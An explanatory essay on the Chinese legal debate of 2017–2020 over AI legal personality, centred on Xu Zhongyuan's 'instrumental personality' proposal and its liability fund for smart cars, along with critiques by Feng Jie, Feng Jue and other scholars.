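# Xu Zhongyuan's limited instrumental personality and the Chinese debate over AI as a legal person, 2017–2020

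## What was the dispute about, and what set it off in 2017?

Between 2017 and 2020, legal scholars in China argued over how to classify intelligent robots in civil law, the branch of law that covers property, contracts and compensation for harm. Civil lawyers distinguish persons, who can own things, make contracts and sue, from the things that persons own and trade. Robots had always counted as things. Scholars disagreed over whether a machine that learns and acts without step-by-step instructions could still count as a thing, or whether legislators should treat it as a person, fully or for a few limited purposes. Xu Zhongyuan of Central South University proposed a limited kind of personhood called instrumental personality (工具性人格).

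The main practical stake was money. If a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian and the law treats the robot as a thing, the pedestrian can claim against its owner, user or manufacturer. If the law treated the robot as a person, the pedestrian could claim against the robot itself, but would need to know whether it had any assets to pay with. In *人工智能体法律主体地位的法理反思*, a study of whether AI can be a legal subject, the legal theorist Feng Jie (冯洁, 2019) collected real accidents from abroad, including a worker's death at a Volkswagen plant in Germany in 2015 and 144 deaths connected with surgical robots in the United States between 2000 and 2013. Feng added that such risks had not yet appeared in China. Factory arms and surgical instruments are also poor examples of machines that decide for themselves, so these cases show that robots hurt people, which nobody disputed, but give little evidence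 that the ordinary rules had failed.

Authorship raised the same problem in a milder form. Sun Zhanli's (孙占利, 2018) survey of the debate over robots' legal personality, *智能机器人法律人格问题论析*, describes the case of XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot whose collected poems went on sale in May 2017 for nearly 50 yuan. Microsoft had already posted XiaoIce's poems online under 27 pen names, and readers had not noticed that the poets were not human. Sun observed that everyone treated XiaoIce as the author, but that it could not hold the copyright because it was not a legal person.

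### Subjects, objects and companies

A legal subject is anyone or anything that can hold rights and owe duties in its own name under the law. This status is called legal personality. A legal object is a thing that legal subjects own, use or trade, and it has no rights or duties. Feng gives the example of a cat. The cat's owner can claim compensation if someone injures it, and can give it to a friend. Both are legal relations between people, and the cat is their object.

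Being human and being a legal subject are different things. Slaves, as Feng pointed out, had no legal personality even though they were human. Companies have it today. A company is a juridical person (法人), an organisation that the law treats as a legal subject separate from its members. If a company rents a warehouse, the company owes the rent. An unpaid landlord sues the company, and any damages come from its assets, normally not from the shareholders' own. A human signs the lease, but lawyers count what the company's officers do under its articles of association as the company's own act, a technique Feng calls attribution (归入).

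The main reason for doing this, in Feng's account, is to separate the company's liability from that of its shareholders. The company's creditors have first claim on its assets, ahead of the shareholders and their personal creditors. Shareholders cannot withdraw their investment when the business gets into difficulty, and they normally risk only what they put in. A legal subject's liability assets (责任财产) are the property from which it must pay its debts and damages. A company has such assets from the day it opens because its founders contribute them, but a robot starts with none, and much of the later argument depends on this.

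### The list of persons in Chinese law

China's legislators were revising their own list of civil subjects in the same year. On 15 March 2017 they adopted the National People's Congress' *General Provisions of the Civil Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), in force from 1 October. Article 2 names three kinds of civil subject: natural persons, juridical persons and unincorporated organisations. (The official English translation has "legal persons" for the second kind, which invites confusion with legal subjects in general.)

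Natural persons are human beings, who can hold rights from birth until death even when they cannot exercise those rights themselves. A child under eight, for example, can own a flat, but a representative has to sell it on the child's behalf. Article 16 also treats a fetus as able to hold rights for inheritance and gifts, though if it is stillborn, the law treats that capacity as never having existed. Legislators were thus already willing to grant a status for one narrow purpose only, though always to a future human being.

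The National People's Congress required juridical persons to have a name, an organisation, a domicile and property or funds, and made each liable with all of its property. Besides companies, the category includes state organs, villagers' committees and foundations. A foundation has no shareholders, only donated property and a board to run it.

Unincorporated organisations, such as partnerships and sole proprietorships, also act in their own name, but their founders or contributors have unlimited liability for any debts the organisation can't pay. Zhang Qijian (张其鉴, 2018), in *民法总则中非法人组织权利能力之证成*, an article on these organisations' capacity to hold rights, complained that the legislators had made them civil subjects without expressly giving them that capacity. Zhang also argued that a group does not need separate assets to be a legal subject, because the state's recognition makes it one, and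 independent liability follows from the form the state has chosen for it. On this view, the legislature can create new kinds of legal subject, as it had just done with unincorporated organisations.

The list did not include robots. Article 115 divides property into movable and immovable things, and a robot easily counts as movable. As late as 2019, Feng could find no Chinese statute or court practice on the legal status of robots.

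### The European Parliament's resolution

The idea of adding robots to the list came to China largely from the European Parliament. On 16 February 2017, the Parliament adopted a resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, by 451 votes to 138 with 20 abstentions, according to its summary of the procedure.

Members worried about a gap in liability. Under existing law a robot cannot be liable, and the rules cover harm that someone can trace to a particular human, such as the manufacturer, operator, owner or user, who could have foreseen and avoided it. A victim who relies on product liability instead must prove the damage, a defect and the causal link between them. Members feared that neither route would work for a machine that learns from its own experience and behaves in ways nobody foresaw. They defined a robot's autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out without outside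 control, and described this as a purely technological matter that does not depend on the robot having a mind.

In paragraph 59 Parliament asked the European Commission, the EU body that drafts legislation, to examine "all possible legal solutions" when it assessed the impact of a future law. Most of the options listed there concern insurance and funds:

- compulsory insurance, taken out by producers or owners, as with cars;
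- a compensation fund, which would pay where no insurance applied but could serve other purposes as well;
- limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who pay into a fund or jointly take out insurance;
- a choice between one general fund and a separate fund for each category of robot;
- a public register in which each robot's number leads to its fund, the fund's contributors and the limits of its liability for property damage.

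Electronic personality comes last, in paragraph 59(f). Parliament had in mind a status created "in the long run", so that at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". It added that this status might apply where robots make autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties. Under paragraph 56, responsibility must for now lie with a human and not a robot.

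Parliament's request was not binding. Parliament made it under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows it to ask the Commission for a proposal. The law firm Dentons explained at the time that the Commission could draft a directive or refuse, provided that it justified the refusal. The Commission did not take up the idea of electronic persons. The request was also narrower than its reputation suggests. An annex set out what the proposed directive should contain, and its section on civil liability called for compulsory insurance and a supplementary fund but did not mention electronic persons. Parliament asked the Commission only to study that idea.

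Chinese authors reported this with varying accuracy. Guo Shaofei (郭少飞, 2018), in *“电子人”法律主体论*, the main Chinese case for electronic persons, accurately described paragraph 59 as one of several measures, and a long-term one. Feng, who opposed the idea, wrote that the resolution recommended giving autonomous robots electronic personality, which overstates the text. Sun relied on a committee draft of May 2016, attributed it to the Commission instead of Parliament, and described it as a demand that robots receive the status along with special rights such as copyright. A reader who knew the resolution only from Feng or Sun could easily have thought that Europe was about to make robots legal persons.

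### Sophia and the State Council's plan

In the most famous example, the Saudi government granted citizenship to Sophia, a talking robot with a woman's face, at the Future Investment Initiative conference on 25 October 2017. According to Guo, Sophia could recognise faces and imitate 62 facial expressions but could not move about freely. Guo counted the grant as a practical precedent for treating AI as a legal subject, but it is a weak one. In describing the grant, Guo names no right that Sophia could exercise and no duty that Sophia owed, and a citizen who can neither own property nor be held liable for damage is hardly a legal subject in civil law. The grant did make the question famous, and Sun and Feng both mention it near the start of their articles.

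A Chinese government plan carried more weight with Chinese lawyers than Sophia's citizenship, which came three months later. On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), which DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) translates as "New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan". Part five, on supporting measures, includes the instruction "明确人工智能法律主体" and then mentions the related rights, duties and liabilities. Guo read this as a call to clarify AI's status as a legal subject, and proposed "electronic person" as the right name for that subject.

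The Chinese wording allows that reading but does not require it. 明确 means "clarify", 人工智能 is AI and 法律主体 is "legal subject", and no particle shows how the two nouns relate. The phrase can mean either AI as a legal subject or the legal subjects involved in AI, such as the developers, operators and users responsible for it. The surrounding text favours the second meaning. In the same sentence the State Council asks for research on civil and criminal liability and for a system of traceability and accountability, and in the next it turns to safety regulation for self-driving cars and service robots. Elsewhere the plan describes intelligent robots as products, with core components, interface standards and safety rules. If the government had meant to announce a new kind of legal person, it would probably have said so at greater length. Still, the phrase appeared in an official document, which gave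 scholars on every side a reason to treat the question as open.

In March 2017, before the plan, a commentary in the Beijing Youth Daily (北京青年报, 2017) had already raised both of the questions that the State Council's phrase does not separate. It called for a clear standard on whether AI can be a legal subject, and for clear rights and duties for developers, operators and users.

### Xu Zhongyuan and the main camps

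The School of Law at Central South University in Hunan lists Xu Zhongyuan (许中缘), a civil-law scholar, as its dean. Xu worked on the mandatory rules of civil law, as in *民法强行性规范研究* (2009), long before writing about robots. Xu set out instrumental personality in the journal *法学评论* (Law Review) in 2018 and applied it to smart-car accidents in *论智能汽车侵权责任立法* (2019).

By 2018 Sun had listed ten positions on the legal personality of robots. Yang Lixin called robots' human-like features artificial quasi-personality (人工类人格) and held that a robot remains a legal object regardless of them. Guo wanted a new kind of legal subject, the electronic person (电子人). Yuan Zeng proposed a limited legal personality (有限法律人格). Shi Guanbin (石冠彬, 2018) proposed a fictional personality (拟制人格), created by statute and backed by compulsory insurance, in *论智能机器人创作物的著作权保护*, an article on copyright in robots' works. Xu's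 proposal is closest to Yuan's and Shi's.

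## What did the two opposing camps propose?

### Robots as things

Yang Lixin (杨立新), a civil-law professor at Renmin University in Beijing, defended the traditional answer in *人工类人格*, a 2018 article in the journal 求是学刊 (Qiushi Xuekan). Yang later restated the argument with Mehrnoush Fanaei, a doctoral student at the same university, in *Legal Status of Intelligent Robots in Chinese Law* (Yang and Fanaei, 2023). They argue that three things make human beings persons in civil law: a human body and brain, an independent will, and the ability to play a role in society. A person must have all three.

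Yang and Fanaei argue that a robot does not meet the bodily requirement for being a person, because it consists of circuits rather than cells and was neither conceived nor born. They give the brain the most weight, holding that a patient whose brain has died is no longer a person even if the body lives on. They accept that a robot can have a will. Humans give it that will at first, but machine learning can develop it until the robot makes its own decisions. They cite AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which learned from its defeats. They also accept that some robots have a social role, citing Sophia, which gives interviews and holds Saudi citizenship. But because a robot lacks the necessary body, they conclude that none will ever become a person, however intelligent it gets.

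The lack of a human body and brain shows that a robot is not a human being, but it does not rule out legal personhood, because companies lack both and Chinese law counts them as persons. Yang and Fanaei also argue that a robot cannot hold rights, perform duties or bear liability. Their claim about rights is circular, since companies could not hold rights either until the law let them. The liability argument is stronger, because a robot has no assets to pay with.

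Yang uses the term artificial quasi-personality (人工类人格) for a distinct kind of thing, not for a status halfway between person and thing. In 2014 a court in Wuxi, in Jiangsu province, described frozen embryos as something in transition between the two, and Yang objected that civil law has no such category. Yang divides things into ordinary ones, such as most movable property; special ones, such as natural forces and currency; and "ethical" ones, such as pets, wild animals and rare plants. Robots belong at the top of the ethical class. Yang and Fanaei argue that if legislators treated robots as ordinary things, the law would ignore the features that call for special protection or restriction, and people would suffer as a result. Legislators could therefore write special rules for robots, as they do for wild animals, but robots would still not own anything.

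Yang and Fanaei would handle harm through product liability under the Tort Liability Law, which was in force until the end of 2020. The victim need not show that anyone was careless, and can claim from either the manufacturer or the seller. Whichever pays can recover the money from the other if the other caused the defect. Yang and Fanaei would make the designer liable too, because a robot's computer system is so complex that its safety depends heavily on the design. If a hacker makes a robot hurt someone, the manufacturer or seller pays first and then claims against the hacker. Yang and Fanaei also count it as a design defect if a robot learns to break the rules its designers gave it.

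Calling it a design defect answers much, but not all, of the European Parliament's worry about machines that learn. Product liability has an exception for development risks: a manufacturer isn't liable if nobody could have detected the defect with the science available when the product went on sale. This exception may well cover behaviour that a robot learns years later. Yang and Fanaei want manufacturers to take out insurance, test more thoroughly and monitor their robots after the sale, so they can warn customers and recall the robots as soon as a defect appears. These measures protect later victims better than the first, because a manufacturer can't recall a robot for a defect that nobody has found yet, and ordinary liability insurance pays only when the insured party is liable.

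Wu Handong (吴汉东) had addressed the comparison to companies more directly a year before Yang, in *人工智能时代的制度安排与法律规制* (2017). According to Shi's later survey of the debate, *人工智能民事主体资格论* (2019), Wu argued that a robot is neither a living human being nor a group of human beings with a will of its own. A company can count as a person because people make its decisions. Foundations don't fit Wu's wording well, since they have no members, but people do sit on their boards. Wu also held that robots lack human character and spirit (心性 and 灵性). Shi replied that these are also hard to find in people without legal capacity, such as very young children, and that every legal system still treats such people as persons.

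Wu was less absolute than Yang. In the passage Sun quotes, Wu wrote only that robots controlled by humans or their organisations do not yet qualify as independent subjects. Sun inferred that a robot beyond such control might qualify. Wu wanted a national strategy and a code of ethics for robots, with special legislation to follow in due course. On this view, present-day robots own nothing, and the people who control them are responsible for them.

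According to Sun, Zheng Ge (郑戈) argued, also in 2017, that legal personality for robots was superfluous because a human ultimately bears the liability, whatever form it takes. Supporters of robot personality therefore had to explain how it would benefit people.

### Robots as persons

Yuan Zeng (袁曾) argued for limited legal personality in *人工智能有限法律人格审视*, published in the journal 东方法学 (Oriental Law) in 2017. Yuan held that AI can already act independently and so qualifies for rights and duties. But because AI can only partly answer for the consequences of its acts, Yuan concluded that its personality must be limited and have its own liability rules. According to Sun's summary, Yuan wanted compulsory liability insurance, a supervision system that puts humans first, and an early AI development law. Yang and Fanaei report that, under Yuan's proposal, even an AI with a will would differ fundamentally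 from a human in its structure and origin.

Compensation would come mainly from the insurance, which would pay the victim even if the AI had no property and was legally a thing. Car insurance already compensates people without treating the car as a person. Yang and Fanaei use Yuan's own premise against the proposal, arguing that if a robot cannot bear the consequences of what it does, it is not a legal subject. Their argument goes too far, since young children cannot bear the consequences of their actions either, yet they are legal subjects. Yang Qingwang and Zhang Lei, who did want AI to have personality, objected that "limited" personality was merely human capacity with parts removed. They proposed a separate, secondary personality (次等法律人格) with a registration system modelled on that for companies.

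Guo Shaofei proposed that the law recognize a new category of person, the electronic person. Guo defined it as a machine or system that has features of human intelligence, acts autonomously and runs on electronic technology. The definition includes software without a body but excludes cash machines and automatic share-trading systems, which lack autonomy because they only carry out steps that people have set in advance. Guo thought that existing AI was autonomous enough for legislators to act, although it still fell short of human intelligence. Guo did not discuss superintelligence.

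Guo cited precedents from practice. In 2010 Japanese officials entered Paro, a furry robot seal that keeps old people company, in a family register, with its inventor as the father. In 2016 the US road safety agency told Google that the software in its self-driving cars could count as the "driver" under federal law. Neither precedent gives much support for making AI a legal person. Google had asked how vehicle safety standards apply to self-driving cars, and a driver in that sense need not be able to own anything or owe anyone money.

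The argument from history is better. Guo observes that the law has often changed who counts as a legal subject, and has included animals and lifeless things as well as humans, so there is room for electronic persons. This history shows that legislators can admit robots, but whether they should depends on the reasons, which were very different in past cases. Freed slaves were human beings whom the law had wronged, while companies became persons because it was useful.

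Guo also argued that electronic persons have the mental and moral capacities that legal personality requires. We can't look inside a machine's mind, so Guo would judge it by what it does. A driverless car adjusts its speed to the traffic, waits at red lights and avoids pedestrians, much as a human driver would. Guo took this to show perception, judgement and reason. But a fairly simple program can stop a car at a red light. If outward behaviour is the test, it is hard to see how a court could separate the autonomous machines Guo wanted to include from the automatic ones Guo wanted to leave out.

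### The care robot

Guo made an economic claim that treating AI as a person would lower transaction costs, meaning the time and money people spend finding information, bargaining and checking up on each other. This argument does not depend on what goes on inside the machine. The example is a care robot that detects that household supplies are running low and orders good but expensive replacements, which the person in its care thinks are poor value.

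If the robot is an object, the user bears all the consequences of the order and has to pay. Guo expects the user to then trust the robot less and supervise it more closely, which defeats much of the purpose of having one. If the robot is an electronic person, it can act as the user's agent, and the ordinary rules of agency determine who is bound by the order. Guo concludes that this makes the transaction much cheaper. Sometimes a robot will depart so far from what its user wanted that the contract is void or voidable, but Guo expects the savings on all the other contracts to outweigh this.

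The rules of agency help the user less than Guo suggests. Under the General Provisions of 2017, an agent who stays within its authority binds the person it acts for. If the user told the robot to keep the cupboard full and set no price limit, the user still has to pay, as before. If the user set a limit of 200 yuan and the robot spent 500, the user can refuse the contract, unless the shop had good reason to think that the robot had authority. When the user refuses, a shop that acted in good faith can claim against the robot as agent, but the robot has no money. Personality has then moved the loss from the user to the shop, and shops will start checking what robots have permission to buy, which is also a transaction cost. A spending limit on the robot's payment account would protect the user just as well without making the robot a legal person.

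The same lack of money affects Guo's rules on harm. Guo proposed that the electronic person be directly liable, while the people or companies responsible for it would be liable only indirectly, and for less than they otherwise would be. Guo defended this as an incentive to develop AI, and feared that developers would otherwise face endless liability for decisions their machines had made.

This resembles a company and its shareholders, but unless the people behind a robot put in capital, as shareholders do, the victim pays for the incentive. Guo partly conceded the problem, writing that the responsibility of electronic persons was still unclear and that legislators would have to settle their property rights and the basis of their liability. Guo saw this as a temporary difficulty and no reason to delay recognition. That order is odd, though, because a robot could owe damages before anyone had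 decided what it could own.

### Personality on conditions

Other scholars accepted that robots were things for now and asked what would have to change. Sun expected three theories to apply one after another as the technology developed.

Under the tool theory (工具论), which Sun thought right for the present, courts apply existing law as far as they can and legislators add as little new law as possible. If a court's software registers a case or freezes an account automatically, the court has acted, not the software. A robot owns nothing, and whoever uses it is responsible for what it does.

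The control theory (控制论) applies when robots are no longer entirely under human control. Sun gives the example of the chatbot poet XiaoIce, which could then hold particular rights such as copyright. However, Sun described this as a roundabout way of putting the poems in the public domain. XiaoIce would own the copyright in name only and would have no royalties from which to pay damages. Legislators could get the same result by declaring that nobody has copyright in a machine's poems.

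Sun expected the law to need the fiction theory (拟制论), which would treat robots as if they were persons, only for strong AI. Strong AI would combine reasoning with something like human consciousness. Such a robot would need its own liability assets and would have to show self-awareness. Sun suggested testing for self-awareness with ideas from the philosophy of AI. One was the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human by conversation. Another was the Chinese room, John Searle's thought experiment about someone who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language.

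Neither the Turing test nor Searle's Chinese room would be much use to a judge. By Sun's own account, a program named Eugene Goostman passed the Turing test in 2014, but people generally did not accept that it could think. Searle devised the Chinese room to show that good answers do not prove understanding, so it is an argument against such tests. Sun also had doubts about self-awareness as a standard and proposed the robot's "humanisation" (人性化) instead, which seems no easier to measure.

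In *论人工智能体法律人格的考量要素* (2019), Peng Chengxin (彭诚信) and Chen Jidong (陈吉栋) criticised both camps and tried to state conditions that a legislator could use. As Shi summarises their position, an AI would have to meet two substantive conditions. It must have a will, meaning that it can create new algorithms by itself or break free of its existing ones, and it must have property. There is also the formal question of whether the law should let an AI become a person by meeting set criteria and completing a step such as registration, as companies do.

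The property condition is the most useful part of this proposal. A robot would have to own something before it became a person, so a victim would have assets to claim against from the first day, and a public register could identify the robot. The test of will is less clear. A program that writes another program on its owner's orders has arguably created a new algorithm, but it has not escaped its own programming. If creating an algorithm is enough, the test is easy to pass. If an AI has to escape its programming, the law would give personality to exactly those machines that their makers can no longer control. Either way, Peng and Chen were describing a possible future law, and a robot would have no personality until it met their conditions.

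*论机器人的法律人格* (2018), an article from Shanghai University's law school, seeks an approach that lawyers could use immediately. It rejects product liability and the comparison with animals as too static for such fast-developing machines, and it rejects agency and electronic personality because AI is still weak. It concludes that AI remains a legal object in principle, but that lawyers can use a legal fiction to treat it as a subject in specific situations. A robot would therefore ordinarily own nothing, and the usual rules on liability for things would apply. Chinese law already uses such a fiction for a fetus, for clear reasons, but with robots someone would still have to decide which situations justify it and whose money would pay for any harm a robot did in them.

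## What did Xu Zhongyuan propose, and does it work?

In 2019 Xu Zhongyuan proposed that a smart car's makers, developers and drivers should pay into a fund to pay for accidents, and that the law should treat the car as a person and the fund as its property. Feng Jue (冯珏, 2020), a critic of the scheme, describes it in *自動走行車による事故の責任分担時の財産基礎*, an article in Waseda University's comparative law journal. (Feng Jue and Feng Jie are different people.) Xu's reasons for calling a machine a person go back to a 2018 article, *论智能机器人的工具性人格*, or "On the Instrumental Personality of Intelligent Robots".

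### The argument from companies

According to Shi's summary of the 2018 article, Xu compared robots with juridical persons, such as companies, to which the German Civil Code gave the capacity to hold rights. The law made companies legal subjects because that was useful to people, not because they had moral standing. Xu held that whether the law recognizes a civil subject always depends on human interests. Legislators can therefore make a robot a legal subject so that it serves people better, without believing that it has a conscience or deserves respect.

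The argument avoids several objections. Yang Lixin's point about bodies and brains applies no more to it than to companies. Xu's robot remains a means, hence the word "instrumental", so the argument also avoids a Kantian objection that Shi records: people are ends and machines only means, so the law must never put the two on the same level. A judge also wouldn't have to test the robot for self-awareness, which Sun's fiction theory requires.

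In exchange, Xu has to show that the status is useful. His 2019 article cites a standard that Fang Shaokun and Zhang Xuxin suggested in 2016, under which something can be a civil subject if recognising it serves the public interest and makes the parties as well off as possible. At a minimum, recognition must not leave any particular group worse off. Feng Jue presents this standard as the basis for Xu's move from an "ethical" to an "economic" idea of personality. With cars, the people most likely to be left worse off are those the cars hit.

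Feng Jue put the burden of proof on supporters of robot personality, who must show that the purpose is necessary and the means reasonable, and regretted that the discussion had done little more than compare robots with companies. Supporters should bear that burden, because companies are useful for reasons that may not apply to cars.

### A fund for the car

Xu preferred the term "smart car" (智能汽车) to "driverless car" because cars at the time still needed drivers. This may be why drivers pay into the fund alongside manufacturers and developers. The fund becomes the car's assets for covering liability. If a smart car runs over a cyclist, the cyclist claims against the car and is paid from the fund. Unlike Guo's electronic person, Xu's car would have money from the start.

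Others had similar ideas. *自动驾驶汽车侵权责任问题研究* (2019), an article from the law school of Shanghai University of International Business and Economics, also proposed independent personality for self-driving cars. In *人工智能机器人的法律责任*, a book extract in Chinese translation, the American lawyer John Frank Weaver (2019) argued that an AI could pay for the harm it does out of insurance or a reserve fund. Shi missed this work when writing in December 2019 that no scholar seemed to have proposed personality as the solution to accidents with self-driving cars. Xu's article, with "instrumental personality" in its subtitle, had come out that April.

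### What happens when the fund runs out?

Feng Jue does not mention any rule on whether the contributors still owe money once the fund is empty. In an invented case where the car's fund holds 1 million yuan and the cyclist's losses come to 3 million, such a rule would determine whether the cyclist could recover the remaining 2 million from the contributors.

If the cyclist can claim only what is in the fund, the contributors have limited liability, as shareholders do, and the cyclist recovers only 1 million of the 3 million yuan loss. Under product liability, a manufacturer whose defective car caused the same injury would owe the full 3 million, so making the car a legal person leaves this cyclist worse off and fails Fang and Zhang's minimum standard. A cyclist who couldn't have proved a defect might be better off, receiving 1 million yuan instead of nothing, and a legislature could decide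 that this benefit justifies the loss to cyclists who could have proved one.

If the contributors owe the other 2 million, the cyclist is paid in full. But then the fund is only the first source of payment, and making the car a legal person has changed little except who is named as the defendant.

Feng Jue seems to have understood the fund as a limit on compensation, and objected that giving each car separate assets greatly restricts what an accident victim can draw on. Feng Jue argued that a legal subject is in principle liable for its debts with all its assets, and that any exception needs a special reason. For companies, the reason is that separate assets let them raise capital quickly, which benefits society enough to make up for what creditors lose. This reason is weaker when a company has only one member, and courts can then disregard its separate personality. It doesn't apply to a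 fund that only pays for accidents, because such a fund raises no capital for business.

In Feng Jie's blunter example, a pet bites a passer-by. Its owner, who has set aside a sum as the pet's "own" property, tells the victim that the pet is liable and has no other money. Feng Jie sees this as a way to avoid paying part of the damages.

Writers with similar schemes were more specific about what happens after the first payment. In the Shanghai article's scheme for privately used cars, the insurer pays first, up to the policy limit. The police then decide the car's share of responsibility, as they would for a human driver, and the car pays the rest from its own property. The car can recover the money from the designer, manufacturer, seller or user.

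Shi would count compulsory insurance as a robot's starting assets and add the robot's earnings, which its owner would hold on its behalf. After a payout, the owner could insure the robot again. If no insurer would cover it, the robot would have to stop dealing with others, and an owner who let it continue would become jointly liable for the consequences.

Weaver's rule is the best for victims. It makes the AI liable only if its supervisor was not at fault, nobody else who dealt with it caused the harm, and the product had no defect. Careless people and makers of defective products would owe as much as before, and the AI's money would go to victims who might otherwise get nothing. Xu's fund could work on the same terms without leaving any victim worse off, but it could do so just as well if the law treated the car as a thing rather than a person.

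Xu cited two British examples of insurance schemes, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 and a 2016 policy for driverless cars. Neither Shi nor Feng Jue reports how Xu meant to combine insurance with the fund. In China, the fund would most naturally supplement compulsory motor insurance. Shen Jianbo (沈建波, 2024) explains in *中国における自動運転車による交通事故責任についての考察（1）* that the insurer pays first, up to a limit, and the people responsible for the vehicle then owe the rest under traffic law. Xu's fund could cover some of that remainder. If it replaced the insurance, each victim's compensation would depend on how much the contributors had paid into that car's fund.

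### Does the car need to be a person?

Feng Jie argued in 2019 against legal personality for robots in general, without naming Xu. In Feng's view, something either is a legal subject or isn't, and how many rights and duties it has is a question only if it is. A company can't go to prison and can pay only with its property, yet it is fully a legal subject. Feng therefore rejected the idea of a "quasi-personality" halfway between persons and things.

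The logic is sound, but it does little to weaken Xu's proposal. Xu only has to accept that "limited" describes a legal subject's capacities rather than its status. A car that can own a fund and lose a lawsuit is a legal subject with few capacities, and so is a fetus under the General Provisions of 2017.

Feng Jie's objection to the comparison with companies is more serious. People act for a company, whereas nobody acts for a robot. If the law connects a robot's conduct with people at all, it attributes that conduct to them, as it attributes a pet's conduct to its owner. Feng Jie adds that a company is a group of people, and lawyers can restate its rights and duties as those of its members, but a robot is something people have made.

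Feng Jie accepts that advanced robots can choose how to reach a goal and correct their own behaviour, but argues that they have no idea what they ought to do. A chimpanzee that stops stealing bananas because its keeper hits it has learned that stealing gets it hit, not that stealing is wrong. Feng Jie thinks a robot learns in the same way, so holding it liable would not teach it that it had done anything wrong.

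These points count mainly against proposals like Guo's, in which robots make contracts and are responsible for their own mistakes. All Xu's fund has to do is pay when a car injures someone, so nobody needs to ask what the car understood. According to Shen, Chinese traffic law already makes the motor vehicle's side pay up to 10% of a pedestrian's losses when that side was not at fault.

People would also have to manage the fund, assess claims and defend lawsuits. Lawyers could attribute those people's acts to the car, just as they attribute officers' acts to a company, but the car itself would then have no part in its own legal affairs. It would be simpler to make the fund the juridical person and leave the car as a thing.

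Feng Jie reached the same conclusion by asking who could pay. The owner, manufacturer or user can pay directly, with the robot treated as their tool or product. They can also set up a fund, alone or together, which, as a juridical person, owes the damages. The law can require them to insure the robot, as it does with motor vehicles, and a fund can cover whatever the insurance does not. Feng Jie even accepted that contributors might not be liable for damages that exceed the fund, if legislators want to encourage the robot industry.

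So legislators can create Xu's fund, with or without a cap, while the car legally remains a thing. This is Feng Jie's most damaging objection, because Xu's only reason for making the car a legal person is that it would be useful, and that reason disappears if people can get the same benefits without it.

### One fund for each car

Unlike Feng Jie, Feng Jue argued directly with Xu. Feng Jue published an article on liability for self-driving cars in 中国法学 (China Legal Science) in late 2018, after Xu's first article, and Xu cited it in April 2019. In June 2019, Feng Jue argued in the newspaper 经济参考报 (Economic Information Daily) that robots were not yet persons in law. The Waseda article of 2020 cited and criticized Xu's fund.

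Feng Jue pointed out that giving every car its own fund divides up money that would be more useful in one place. The founders of a company do the opposite, pooling scattered money so that the company can do business with it. Money that can only pay for accidents also can't be used for anything else, much as banks have less to put into the market when they must hold larger reserves against risk. Nobody knows in advance which cars will crash, so most of the funds would sit untouched while a few ran out. Insurers avoid this by collecting premiums from everyone and paying wherever accidents happen.

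Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 cars each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious accident in a given year, and that each accident causes losses of 1 million yuan. There would be ten accidents a year on average, costing 10 million yuan in total. An insurer could cover that with premiums of about 1,000 yuan a car, plus something for its own costs and for bad years. If every car instead had a separate fund big enough for one accident, the funds would add up to 10 billion yuan. If that money could have earned one percentage point more elsewhere, the contributors would lose 100 million yuan a year, ten times the cost of the accidents.

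Smaller funds don't solve the problem. With 1,000 yuan in each, the ten victims could claim only 10,000 yuan in total, while another 9.99 million yuan would sit unused in the funds of cars that had hit nobody.

These figures assume that accidents are independent of one another. Feng Jue warned that this may not hold for self-driving cars, because a software failure could spread through the network and affect many of them at once. Feng Jue raised this as an objection to compensation funds, but it is also a problem for insurance. If a faulty update made 1% of the 10,000 cars crash, the losses would be 100 million yuan, ten times the year's premiums, and the insurer would need reserves or reinsurance to survive. Separate funds of 1 million yuan per car have an advantage here because they would cover every victim, but keeping 10 billion yuan idle is a very expensive way to prepare for a loss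 of 100 million.

Feng Jue also considered a precedent from Roman law that seems to favour Xu. The head of a household could give a son or slave a *peculium*, money or other property to trade with independently, and was liable for the resulting debts only up to its value. The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo had suggested a digital version for robots. Feng Jue replied that a slave's *peculium* and a company's assets are working capital, used to buy and sell, whereas a car's fund would only be held to pay claims.

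The contrast is less clear for a robot taxi, which sells rides and needs electricity and repairs. Feng Jue conceded that such a car seems to take part in trade and that its assets could grow or shrink. But running every car as a separate business would be far more expensive than having one operator manage the whole fleet. A fleet of ten thousand would need a separate set of accounts for each car, and it is hard to see how this would benefit passengers, owners or victims.

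Xu's scheme also raises a safety concern. American authors had proposed replacing liability for self-driving cars with a compensation fund modeled on the US vaccine fund, which is financed by a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents. Feng Jue thought the comparison poor because bad reactions to established vaccines are rare and fairly evenly spread, and strict drug regulation helps keep them rare, while self-driving technology is still immature and manufacturers need the pressure of liability to improve it. Xu's scheme would weaken that pressure if it capped what manufacturers owe, since a company that has paid its fixed contribution has less reason to prevent the next accident. Feng Jue did not object to manufacturers buying insurance or setting up a joint fund, as long as they remained liable for accidents with all their assets.

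Xu could meet many of these objections by pooling the money for all the cars in one fund. Feng Jue noted that the European Parliament's options did not include a separate fund for each robot. A common fund would match money to risk as an insurer does. But no single car would own the fund, so it could hardly count as that car's liability assets, and the obvious legal person would again be the fund.

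### Is Xu's a middle position?

Shi lists Xu and Yuan among the scholars who affirm legal personality for AI, even though Xu regards AI as a tool, and notes that the affirmers generally want only a limited kind of personality. Feng Jie also counts supporters of limited personality as affirmers. Feng Jie's example of a middle position is Yi Jiming, who held that AI no longer fit the category of things but was still a tool, and so was neither a thing nor a person.

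Under Xu's proposal, the car is a legal person because it owns the fund and owes the damages. Xu therefore sided with the camp that supported legal personality for AI. The label "middle position" fits Xu's reasons better than this conclusion, since Xu agreed with Yang Lixin that robots exist to serve people. Xu's argument also doesn't depend on Yuan's premise that AI can act independently, because companies are legal persons even though they can act only through people.

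## Where did the debate settle?

Yang Lixin's side won in legislation and in the courts. Chinese law in 2026 still treats AI as a thing and holds people or organisations liable for what it does. Scholars never reached a consensus, and some were still proposing legal personality for AI in 2024.

### Scholarship

Shi Guanbin, who had proposed a fictional personality for robots in 2018, reviewed the debate in December 2019. Shi found nothing in legal theory that ruled out personality for AI and thought compulsory insurance would make it workable, but saw no urgent need for it because existing law was still adequate.

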